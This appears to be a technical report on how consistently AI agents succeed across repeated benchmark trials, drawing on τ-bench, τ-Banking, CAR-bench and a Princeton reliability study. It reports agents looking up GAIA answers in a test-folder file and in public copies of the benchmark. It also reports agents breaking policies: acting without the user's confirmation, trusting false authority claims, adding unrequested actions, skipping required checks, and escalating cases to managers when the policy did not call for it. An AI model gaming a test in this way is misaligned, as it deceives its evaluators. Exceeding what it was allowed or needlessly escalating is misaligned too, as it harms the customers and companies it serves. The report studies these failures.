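The final state of the database doesn't show whether an agent admitted a limitation or asked a needless question, so CAR-bench's simulated user attaches a control word, hidden from the agent, to each message. In the hallucination tasks, the simulated user is told which component is missing and uses one word if the agent admits the limitation and another if it fabricates an answer. Code checks 12 of the policies and a language model judges the other seven. Because these checks cover the agent's conduct during the conversation, CAR-bench can penalise an agent for sending an email without the user's confirmation, the kind of breach that τ-bench misses.

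The drawback is a less dependable grader. If it wrongly failed 2% of correct trials at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^3 of 94% and a pass^8 of 85%. CAR-bench's main measure is pass^3. The CAR-bench website describes "Pass^1" as success in at least one trial, which is pass@3 in standard notation.

### Errors in the answer keys

Comparing databases avoids this kind of noise, but it gives wrong grades when the answer key is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon checked every τ-bench task against the policy and listed faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the key includes a $150 certificate. In another, the booking in the key names Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson as passengers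 instead of Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson. In a retail task involving Mei Davis's order, the key includes exchanging an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. Princeton HAL, which publishes results for the airline tasks, also mentions requests that are impossible because their dates have passed.

Vague instructions were even more common. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the airline instructions and 53 of the retail ones under-specified. For instance, some customers ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have two on file, and only one matches the answer key.

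They estimate that the faults capped scores at about 70% for airline tasks and 92% for retail tasks. If all 24 faulty airline tasks had been impossible, the airline cap would have been 52%. Some of the listed faults probably never affected a grade. One retail correction deletes a stray calculation, and another lets the agent cancel two orders in either sequence, which should leave the same final database.

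At least one of the corrections is debatable. In that task, a customer says that someone at the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. Under the original answer key, the agent should look up the booking and leave it unchanged, but under the corrected key it should cancel. The airline's cancellation rules make no exception for such a claim, which the agent cannot check, so the original answer may well have been right.

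The faults carried over into τ² along with the airline and retail tasks. τ³ included more than 75 task fixes, according to *MAD-OPD* and the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit. Sierra credits many of them to Amazon's audit and to outside contributors, including Anthropic. Sierra lists telecom among the changed domains, but *MAD-OPD* describes it as unchanged. Airline or retail scores from before and after the fixes are not comparable, even for the same agent.

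### How a wrong key distorts pass^k

The table shows how an agent that follows the policy perfectly on every trial does on a single task, depending on the key. The last row assumes that the agent reaches each of the two valid results half the time.

| Answer key | pass^1 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contradicts the policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts only one of two valid results | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0 |

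When the answer key contradicts the policy, an agent that correctly follows the policy in all eight trials is marked as failing all eight. Its scores are the same as those of an agent that makes the same mistake every time. If 30% of tasks have such keys, the policy-following agent's pass^k is 70% for every k, and becoming more consistent can't raise it. An agent that improperly sends the $150 certificate in every trial is scored as perfectly reliable on that task.

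An answer key that accepts only one of two valid results makes a dependable agent look erratic. One τ-bench retail key accepts "no longer needed" as the reason for a cancellation but not "ordered by mistake", although Cuadron and colleagues consider both acceptable. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, of which 30 have sound keys, 10 have keys that contradict the policy, and 10 have keys like this one. An agent that always follows the policy and chooses each valid result half the time would have a pass^1 of 70% and a pass^8 of about 60%, and the drop would come entirely from the keys.

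Errors in the keys can also change which model appears to be best. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original airline tasks and on a corrected version with clearer instructions, averaging over three runs. On the original tasks, GPT-5 scored lowest at 45.3%, behind Qwen3-Thinking at 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 51.3%. With 50 tasks, gaps that small could easily be due to chance. On the corrected version, GPT-5 scored highest at 78.9%, ahead of Claude at 72.1% and Qwen3 at 58.5%.

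Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty tasks and compared results on the remaining 26 with those on all 50. In Princeton HAL's tables, the highest accuracy is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the reduced set, although the removed tasks may also have been harder. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success, improved noticeably, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which fits the table, where a key that contradicts the policy leaves outcome consistency at 1.

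## Repeated-trial results for models with and without reasoning

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single trial and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. It wrote no extended reasoning before acting, whereas most leading agents now run on reasoning models and score far higher on average. Testing the same model with reasoning on and off gives the clearest evidence of reasoning's effect, because a comparison between GPT-4o and a 2026 model also reflects differences in size, training data and training in tool use.

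### GPT-5.2 with reasoning on and off

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model whose users can choose how much it reasons, on the 97 tasks of τ-Banking. They ran it with high reasoning and with none, and compared five ways for it to consult the bank's 698 documents. Two were search tools that rank documents by similarity of meaning, each using a different embedding model (a program that turns text into numbers so that similar passages get similar numbers). A third search tool, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. In the terminal setting, the agent searched the documents as files from a command line. In the last setting, it received the documents each task required and did not have to search.

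| How the agent got the documents | pass^1, high reasoning | pass^1, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning (text-embedding-3-large) | 23.5% | 8.3% |
| Search by meaning (Qwen3-emb-8b) | 24.7% | 12.4% |
| Search by shared words (BM25) | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Terminal | 25.5% | 11.6% |
| Required documents supplied | 32.7% | 15.7% |

Reasoning at least doubled single-trial success in every setting, though the five comparisons use the same tasks and so are not independent. The gain also appeared when the agent did not have to search, so reasoning helped it apply the bank's rules as well as find them. GPT-5.2 without reasoning also searched poorly. Using text-embedding-3-large, it found 28% of the documents it needed, while Claude Opus 4.5 with high reasoning found 57% with the same tool.

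The improvement took more time and money. With terminal search, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning took roughly nine times as long per task as Claude Opus 4.5, which scored almost the same (24.7%).

The highest pass^4 that Shi and colleagues found for any agent that had to search was 13.4%, from GPT-5.2 with high reasoning and the Qwen3 search tool. Its pass^1 was 24.7%. With four trials on each of 97 tasks, these percentages correspond to 96 successes in 388 trials and 13 tasks solved all four times. Those 13 tasks account for 52 of the successes. The other 44 came from between 15 and 44 tasks that the agent solved one, two or three times, so it solved more tasks inconsistently than it solved every time.

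Reasoning raised every-attempt success in this setting. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a pass^1 of 12.4%. An agent's pass^4 can't be higher than its pass^1, so its pass^4 could have been at most 12.4%, and only if it had been perfectly consistent. With reasoning, the share of tasks it solved in all four trials was higher than that.

With reasoning, GPT-5.2's ratio of pass^4 to pass^1 was 0.54, so after one success on a task, the chance that three more trials would all succeed was 54%. Without reasoning, a pass^4 of 6.7% would have given the same ratio. A lower score would mean that reasoning improved consistency, and a higher one that it did not.

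Claude Opus 4.5 was still inconsistent when it received the required documents. Its average score of 39.7% was the best in the study, but its pass^4 was 26.8%. It solved 26 tasks every time and at least 17 others only some of the time. Consistency also varied among reasoning models. Gemini 3 Flash had a respectable pass^1 of 20.6% with terminal search, but its score fell more sharply than GPT-5.2's as the number of required successes rose.

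### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remain after dropping those with faulty answer keys. The other was GAIA, whose 165 questions each have one checkable answer and require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reran tasks with reworded instructions and simulated faults, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

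Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months that the models span, while overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. They were not significantly more consistent than the others on the airline tasks.

"Reliability" here is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when instructions or conditions change, and predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Consistency is the average of three scores, which measure how similar the agent's outcomes, steps and costs are from run to run. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only one ninth of reliability, and pass^k is not included, so the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy doesn't directly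 show how much success on every attempt has improved.

The composite also had limited room to rise because robustness was already high. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, scored 0.98 for robustness, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored 0.97, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.5* pages. Accuracy rose by 59 percentage points between the two models, while the composite rose from 0.70 to 0.89, mostly because predictability improved.

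Different temperature settings complicate the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's choices. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so they ran at their providers' defaults. If those defaults include some random sampling, as is usual, the reasoning models were at a disadvantage on consistency, which may partly explain why the difference on the airline tasks was not significant. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a temperature of zero may overstate how reliable agents are in practice, since the most accurate settings are sometimes more random.

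### Why weak models can look consistent

Princeton's *Key Findings* page reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. That may be true, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that weak models fail the same tasks every time, which raises outcome consistency as much as repeated success does.

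The results for individual models on the airline tasks can help separate consistent success from consistent failure. Their accuracy figures fit three runs per task rather than the five described in the paper. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives an accuracy of 60.3%, which matches 47 successes in 78 runs (three runs of 26 tasks). Five runs of each task would make 130, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives 60.3%. With three runs, a task scores 1 for outcome consistency if all the results match and 1/9 if they split two to one. The number of tasks with matching results can therefore be calculated from the average score, and the accuracy limits how many of those tasks were successes.

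| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with three matching results (of 26) | Tasks solved all three times (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 19 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 20 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 21 | 18 or 19 |

Outcome consistency was barely higher for GPT-5.5 than for Claude 3 Haiku, with matching results on only two more tasks. But pass^3 rose from between 4% and 12% to around 70%. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent because it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time.

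Agents with very different accuracy can also be equally consistent on GAIA. In Princeton HAL's results, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of the questions correctly and the most accurate answered 79.2%, but both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models became more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, which they attribute to the models consistently failing them.

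This explains only part of the inconsistency on GAIA. GPT-5.5's consistency score, which includes its steps and costs, was 0.84 on the airline tasks but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues think that τ-bench's structured tools and closed database may make it easier for agents to behave consistently, while an agent on the open web can approach a task in many ways. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computing they used also varied widely.

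Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the study, also reports that in earlier runs on GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file in the test folder or in copies of the benchmark on public websites. An agent that looks up an answer will tend to be both right and consistent. The Princeton group blocked access to these sources before running the final version of the study, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

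The study includes GPT-5.2 twice, once with medium reasoning and once with no setting named. The table shows the second entry, which presumably ran without reasoning, OpenAI's default for that model. An earlier round of the study also tested the model at the highest reasoning setting. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives an accuracy of 67.7% for that run, about seven points above the default entry. The run's outcome consistency was 0.538 under the older formula, which counted only tasks whose results all matched, so 14 of the 26 tasks had the same result in all five attempts. Its pass^3 was between 45% and 57%, depending on how the successes were distributed among the other 12 tasks, compared with 46% or 50% for the default entry. There are too few tasks to tell whether reasoning made GPT-5.2 more dependable on airline requests.

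### Three ways to judge the gap

The claim that reasoning has done little to close the gap between average and every-attempt success could mean that pass^k has hardly risen, that the drop from pass^1 to pass^k is as large as before, or that pass^k is still the same fraction of pass^1. CAR-bench, the test of in-car assistants, reports the scores needed to check all three for ten models. The drop and the ratio in the table are calculated from those scores.

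| Model | pass^3 | pass@1 | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
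| Qwen3-32B | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The leaderboard doesn't list reasoning settings, and several of these models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude models, can run with or without reasoning. The clearest contrast from a single developer is between GPT-5, a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1, which is not one, although they also differ in many other ways.

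Pass^3 was 17 points higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1. However, the drop was slightly bigger for GPT-5, at 11 points against nine, and the ratio rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. Reliability therefore improved by almost half when measured by pass^3 alone, but became a little worse when measured by the drop.

The disagreement is greater when GPT-5.2 replaces GPT-5. GPT-5.2's pass^3 was still 16 points above GPT-4.1's, but its drop was much larger, at 15 points, and its ratio was slightly lower (0.78 against 0.80), a difference small enough to come from rounding in the published scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had a much higher pass^3 and ratio than GPT-4.1 but the same drop.

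The measures diverge because an improving agent tends to solve new tasks only some of the time at first. Suppose an old agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest. A new agent always solves 55 and solves another 20 half the time.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^3 | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| New | 65% | 57.5% | 7.5 points | 0.88 |

If the old agent's 40 tasks are among the new one's 55, the new agent is at least as good on every task. Its drop is still larger and its ratio lower, because the 20 tasks it sometimes solves add ten points to pass^1 but only 2.5 to pass^3.

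For someone choosing between agents, pass^k is the most useful of these measures because it rises only when the agent succeeds more often. The ratio measures only how likely the agent is to repeat a success, and the drop shows how much the headline score overstates success on every attempt. By these figures, reasoning models succeed on every attempt at appreciably more tasks than before, but they have not reliably reduced the drop or raised the ratio.

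Ranking agents by average score can also give the wrong order for consistency. GPT-5.2 has the highest pass@1 on the leaderboard, one point above Claude Opus 4.6, but its pass^3 is five points lower than Claude's. It also has a higher pass@1 than GPT-5 but a slightly lower pass^3.

The gap between models also depends on the type of task. On CAR-bench's ordinary tasks, GPT-5.2's pass^3 was 0.61, against 0.57 for GPT-4.1. On tasks where something the agent needs is missing, it was 0.57 against 0.31, and on ambiguous requests 0.42 against 0.22. GPT-5.2's advantage in succeeding on every attempt therefore came almost entirely from tasks where the agent has to notice a problem before acting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on ordinary tasks, at 0.80, but below 0.50 on each of the other two types.

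The website defines its single-trial score unusually, so the pass@1 column may show pass@3 instead. In that case, the drop would be the share of tasks solved in some trials but not all, and the ratio would be the share of tasks solved every time among those solved at least once. The pass^3 column is the same either way.

### The picture in December 2026

By December 2026 the best average on τ-Banking had reached 51.3%, about twice the best score that Shi and colleagues found for an agent that had to search. With that average, pass^4 could be anywhere from 7%, if every task is equally hard for the agent, to 51.3%, if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. If the new agent had the same ratio of pass^4 to average score as GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, its pass^4 would be about 28%. That would be double the earlier record, but the agent would still fail at least once in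 four attempts on nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

Other recent scores are also averages. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many model providers, ran τ²'s airline tasks itself and listed GPT-5.1 first at 80.0% on November 20, 2026. It uses the benchmark to compare providers serving the same model, so its ranking is not a good guide to which model is most capable. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5.2 had already averaged 98.7%, according to *5 Takeaways from GPT-5.2’s model card for AI Agents*, a summary of OpenAI's results by the software vendor Credal.

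The newest models in the Princeton study date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since, so its results may not hold for today's best agents.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss an objection to measuring reliability at all. An agent that is right 100% of the time is also consistent and can truthfully state complete confidence in every answer. If models keep improving, they will become reliable too, so developers could concentrate on average success. The same reasoning applies to fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group than for another.

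They reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They expect this gap to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, two agents may have the same average even though one fails on the same tasks every run, which is manageable, and the other fails on different tasks from run to run. An agent can also do well on a benchmark's exact wording and much worse on a slight rephrasing, which its average score would not reveal.

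The Princeton group's own results support the point about equal averages. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page covers 13 agents from the earlier round of the study, with five runs of each task. One agent had an accuracy of 59.2% and got the same result in all five runs on 17 of the 26 tasks. Another had a higher accuracy, 65.4%, but got the same result every time on only eight. The first agent must have solved at least nine tasks in all five runs to reach its accuracy, while the second can't have solved more than eight that consistently. The less accurate agent therefore solved more tasks on every attempt, though possibly only one more.

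The claim that benchmarks will always get harder is less convincing. Harder benchmarks explain why published scores stay well below 100%, but a phone company's requests don't get harder when researchers write a new test. On a fixed set of tasks, agents can score close to 100%, as GPT-5.2 does on τ²'s telecom tasks, where it averages 98.7%. Its pass^8 must therefore be between 90% and 98.7%, however the failures are distributed across tasks, while an agent that averages 60% can have a pass^8 anywhere from under 2% to 60%. For eight attempts at telecom tasks like these, measuring pass^k separately adds little information.

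Repeated-trial results add much more to the average when the number of attempts is large. If GPT-5.2's failures were spread evenly over the telecom tasks, the chance of 100 successes in a row on a randomly chosen task would be about 27%. If all the failures came from a few tasks that it never solves, the chance would be 98.7%. Both cases produce the same high average, but a company that handles the same request hundreds of times a day would need to know which one applies.

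## Following a written policy through a whole conversation

A customer-service agent can fail a trial by making one mistake in a long procedure. A single request can contain many chances for a mistake, as in the τ-Banking task that Shi and colleagues print in full.

Yuki Nakamura asks to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. Under the bank's protocol, the agent first checks that the customer has no pending disputes, no replacement card on order and no unpaid balance, and has held the account for long enough. Nakamura owes $75, so the agent must offer to pay it from Nakamura's checking account. It must then check whether Nakamura tried to close the card in the past year, because the bank makes no offer to stay to customers who did. Next, it asks for the customer's reason for closing the card and logs it. If the reason is the fee, those who have been customers for at least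 two years get a one-year waiver, and the rest can switch to a card with no fee. Nakamura has held the card for three years and will accept a waiver, but doesn't know that waivers exist and never asks for one.

### What each turn demands

The agent has to find the rule, notice that it applies, check the facts in the database, act or refuse, and hold to its decision if the customer objects. Each step can go right in one trial and wrong in the next.

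Whether an agent finds the relevant rule depends on what it searches for and when. In a later update on the benchmark, Shi and colleagues report that the weakest agents search once at the start and work from whatever they find, while the strongest search again whenever the customer raises something new. An agent that searches only once may find the rule for a customer's second problem in a trial where the customer mentions it in the first message, but miss it in a trial where the customer mentions it halfway through.

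An agent may have to work out which rule applies from a few words. Nakamura is scripted to say that the fee is too high for how often the card gets used, and the protocol treats cost and lack of use as separate reasons. The correct reason to log is cost, which leads the agent to offer the waiver. If the agent logs lack of use, it will remind the customer of the card's benefits instead and leave the wrong reason in the database.

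The agent has to get the current date from a tool to check how long the customer has held the card. The account dates from November 2022, and the simulated conversation takes place in November 2025. An agent that guessed a date in early 2024 would conclude that the customer has held the card for less than two years.

After the agent pays off the balance, the customer asks whether it can close the card. If the agent simply agrees, it skips the rest of the protocol. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a program for checking agents' actions, describes a company policy as a set of preconditions that the agent must verify, offer and confirm before each change. So whether a change is allowed depends on the conversation so far as well as the database.

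Another simulated customer, Jordan Chen, tests whether the agent holds to its decision. Chen wants to close two accounts and open two others, starting with a closure. The bank won't open a business account for anyone who has a closed account, so the agent has to do the openings first. Chen objects that it is more logical to clean up before adding anything new, and the agent fails the task if it gives in.

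Small error rates at each step add up quickly. Suppose a request has six steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the request on 74% of trials (0.95⁶), and its chance of succeeding in four trials out of four is only 29%.

### How GPT-4o failed in 2024

Yao and colleagues examined 115 GPT-4o conversations, one for each τ-bench retail task, and found 40 failures. Four came from faulty instructions to the simulated customer, and the researchers sorted the other 36 by hand.

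In 55% of them, about 20 conversations, the agent put a wrong detail into a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter rather than a battery or USB power. The agent didn't choose the one lamp in the catalogue that matched the request, and the customer accepted its suggestion without checking.

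In another 25%, about nine conversations, the agent made a wrong decision. The shop's policy allows only one exchange call per order, so the agent must collect all the items first. When a customer asked to exchange "a couple of items", GPT-4o exchanged one straight away and could not exchange the second. The customer had agreed to the first exchange without knowing the rule.

In the remaining 19%, about seven conversations, the agent finished only part of the request. One customer wanted the address corrected on every order, and the agent stopped after checking one.

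More than half of the failures involved facts rather than rules. Since each task ran only once, the breakdown doesn't separate mistakes that GPT-4o would make every time from those it would make occasionally.

Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's instructions and ran the tasks again.

| Model | Retail pass^1, with policy | Retail pass^1, without | Airline pass^1, with policy | Airline pass^1, without |
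|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

GPT-4o lost two-thirds of its airline successes but hardly any of its retail ones. It had handled the retail tasks mostly through common sense, helped by tools that reject some forbidden actions, such as exchanging an order that has not arrived. The airline's rules on baggage, fares and membership are harder to guess. GPT-3.5 lost little in the airline tasks because it had hardly been using those rules.

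A good retail score in 2024 was therefore weak evidence that an agent could follow a policy. If a company's rule is unusual, an agent that relies on common sense will make the same mistake in every trial.

### Applying a bank's rules with every document supplied

Common sense helps little in τ-Banking. When Shi and colleagues gave four models no access to the bank's documents, none succeeded on more than 2.3% of trials. When the researchers supplied every required document, any remaining failures came from how the agent used the rules.

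| Model | pass^1 | pass^4 | Ratio | Tasks solved all four times (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 39.7% | 26.8% | 0.68 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.54 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 33.8% | 19.6% | 0.58 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.40 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 18.6% | 0.57 | 18 |
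| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 6.2% | 0.39 | 6 |

Even the best model failed on most trials when it was given the right rules. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning had almost the same average, but GPT-5.2 solved 18 tasks every time, while Gemini solved only 13 every time.

The full results also give modest evidence that reasoning made GPT-5.2 more consistent, not only more successful. The ratio was higher with reasoning in four of the five settings and about the same in the fifth (0.48 against 0.50). With the Qwen3 search tool, for example, pass^4 without reasoning was 4.1%, but it would have needed to be 6.7% to match the ratio with reasoning. The evidence is only modest because the version without reasoning never solved more than six tasks in all four trials.

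To see why agents failed, Shi and colleagues had language models explain the unsuccessful trajectories from all settings and then grouped the explanations. They describe four types of error, which account for a little under half of the failures.

About 14.5% involved products that affect one another. In one example, a customer wanted the highest interest on savings. Some documents advertised a higher rate for customers who paired a savings account with a particular credit card, and many agents recommended that pair even though other savings accounts paid more without the card.

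In about 5% of cases, the agent did things in the wrong order. For example, a customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them, dispute first.

Another 4% or so came from trusting the customer too much. In one task, the agent files a dispute and the system reports that it is under review. The customer later asks for the money, claiming that the bank has approved all the disputes. Many agents paid without checking the claim.

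The largest group of errors, about 23%, combined inefficient searching with unwarranted assumptions. In one example, a customer didn't name a type of account when asking which had the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and never looked at other types of account. These errors seem especially likely to appear in some trials and not others, because a guess is sometimes right and the customer sometimes words the question fully enough that the agent doesn't need to guess.

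Later models did better. In their update, Shi and colleagues gave each agent both kinds of search tool and a command line. GPT-5.5 reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. That pass^4 is roughly one and a half times the 13.4% that was the highest in the original study for an agent that had to search. Shi and colleagues describe it as more than double, but they are comparing it with a figure of 9.3% at launch. Many models still took the right actions and then added others that nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when they ordered a replacement card.

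### Which rules agents break

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check agents' trajectories on the τ-bench airline tasks for broken rules. They looked for unauthorised changes, missed identity checks, wrong charges or refunds, and agents that gave way to emotional appeals, threats or false claims of authority.

The most recent models broke noticeably fewer rules than the older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common fault across the models, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exact calculation. This resembles the 2024 retail failures, in which wrong details were more common than wrong decisions.

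Rabanser and colleagues list the use of a language model as judge among their study's limitations. The judge, GPT-4o, had completed only about a third of the airline tasks as an agent, although spotting a violation afterwards may be easier than avoiding one. Its instructions also count a cancellation as unauthorised only if the customer did not ask for it or confirm it, so the judge may miss cases where an agent misreads the fare rules and cancels an ineligible ticket at the customer's request.

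The severity scale is lenient too. The judge rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions label scores of 6 to 8, a range that includes exposed personal data, as high severity, but the study's harm score counts them as medium.

The violation counts are averages per run, so they do not show whether an agent breaks the same rule every time or different rules on different runs.

### The same rule with different customers

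*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent follows a rule every time. It tests 20 models on 132 customer-service cases with written policies. Each case runs three times with a neutral customer and once with each of eight other types, such as one who gives up early or wants to know the reason for every outcome. To complete a case, the agent must reach the right decision, make the required look-ups beforehand and end the conversation as the policy prescribes.

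The detailed analysis covers 14 of the models. Twelve of these made the right decision in 91% to 97% of conversations but completed only 56% to 94%. For most models, the most common type of failure was one where the agent made the right decision but didn't follow the procedure correctly. In 67% of these procedural failures the agent never made a required look-up, and in another 27% it made one only after deciding.

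The agents mostly skipped look-ups that would not have changed the answer, such as checking the customer's membership level, and rarely skipped identity checks. τ-bench, which does not grade look-ups, would have passed many of these conversations. The customer might not notice the skipped look-ups, but a company that has to prove it made certain checks would.

Completion also depended on the type of customer, falling by an average of 7.5 percentage points with customers who wanted reasons and by 7.2 points with those who gave up and left before the agent had finished. Customers who wanted reasons often prompted agents to pass the case to a manager unnecessarily. The gap between two customer types was much larger for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, which completed 94.7% of cases with customers who doubted themselves and 72.0% with those who wanted reasons. In one case, 17 models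 correctly restored a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager, although the policy required them to close the case.

Deng and colleagues average the three neutral trials instead of reporting pass^3, but their totals give upper and lower bounds on how many cases a model handled correctly every time. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, failed in 85 of its 1,452 conversations. It therefore handled between 47 and 124 of the 132 cases correctly every time. The lower figure assumes that each failure fell on a different case, and the higher one that the failures fell on as few cases as possible.

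All these tests assume that the policy has one correct reading. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around unclear parts of Amazon's real return policy, such as what counts as "unused". Each request is paired with ten simulated customers. The four models tested often disagreed on identical cases, though each agreed with itself more than with the others. Extraverted and neurotic customers got more favourable outcomes than agreeable ones.

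Human annotators also disagreed about which outcomes were plausible, so a pass^k score for such cases would depend on an arbitrary answer key. A company can still check whether customers with the same case get the same answer. If they don't, it may be better to clarify the rule than to change the agent.

### Longer conversations and earlier decisions

*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of instructions that apply throughout a conversation, found that models followed even a single instruction less accurately as the conversation grew longer. Accuracy fell much more steeply when users added several instructions over time.

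Forgetting does not fully explain this. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) studied models developing research ideas over several turns and found that they broke constraints they could still restate when asked. Asking an agent to repeat a policy is therefore a poor test of whether it will comply.

Mild pushback does less damage than might be expected. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested this by having an employee ask an agent to double-check its answer. Answers that followed the rules stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time, though at 80% an agent would still give up one correct refusal in five when merely asked to check again. Agents that had broken a rule often corrected themselves, but some models, including GLM, abandoned correct answers and kept wrong ones.

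An agent's own correct decisions can also lead it to violate a policy later. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents queues of ten requests, such as deleting old files. One file was under a legal hold, so the agent had to keep it. In half the queues, an earlier file had been under a similar hold that the legal department had since lifted, so deleting it was correct. In the other half, the earlier file was ordinary.

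All 13 models broke the rule more often after the lifted hold, although the difference could have been chance for two of them. Nemotron-3.5 was the most affected, keeping the rule in 94.5% of queues with the ordinary file and 47.1% with the lifted hold. Qwen3.5-9B went from one violation in 192 queues to 45. When Tian and colleagues stated each item's status beside it, the effect shrank by at least 87% in every model they tested this way. The models had apparently copied their earlier decision instead of checking the new file.

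These were small models that can run on a single graphics processor, tested with reasoning switched off, and the effect was much weaker in some of them. But it also appeared with reasoning switched on in τ²'s telecom domain, where all four models tested were more likely to lift a phone suspension against the rules just after correctly lifting a similar one. In an ordinary conversation, customers may raise their requests in a different order each time, so an agent could meet the permitted case first in one trial and the forbidden one first in the next.

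Tian and colleagues also measured how consistently models follow a rule by sending the same forbidden request in ten separate sessions. When each session included an earlier, correct exception to the rule, the most affected model carried out the request at least once across the ten sessions in about three-quarters of the cases.

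## Run-to-run spread in coding and terminal benchmark scores

When an agent completes a task on some attempts and fails it on others, its total benchmark score also changes from one run (one attempt at every task in the benchmark) to the next. Developers compare coding agents mostly by these totals, and the differences at the top are often tiny. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard of 113 coding tasks on which the top four models are within 0.9 points of one another, which is equivalent to one task.

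### From flaky tasks to a total score

A flaky task is one that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails under the same conditions. An attempt scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. If the attempts are independent, the variances add up across tasks. The benchmark score is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks, N, so its standard deviation (SD) from one run to the next is

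SD = √(sum over tasks of p(1 − p)) / N

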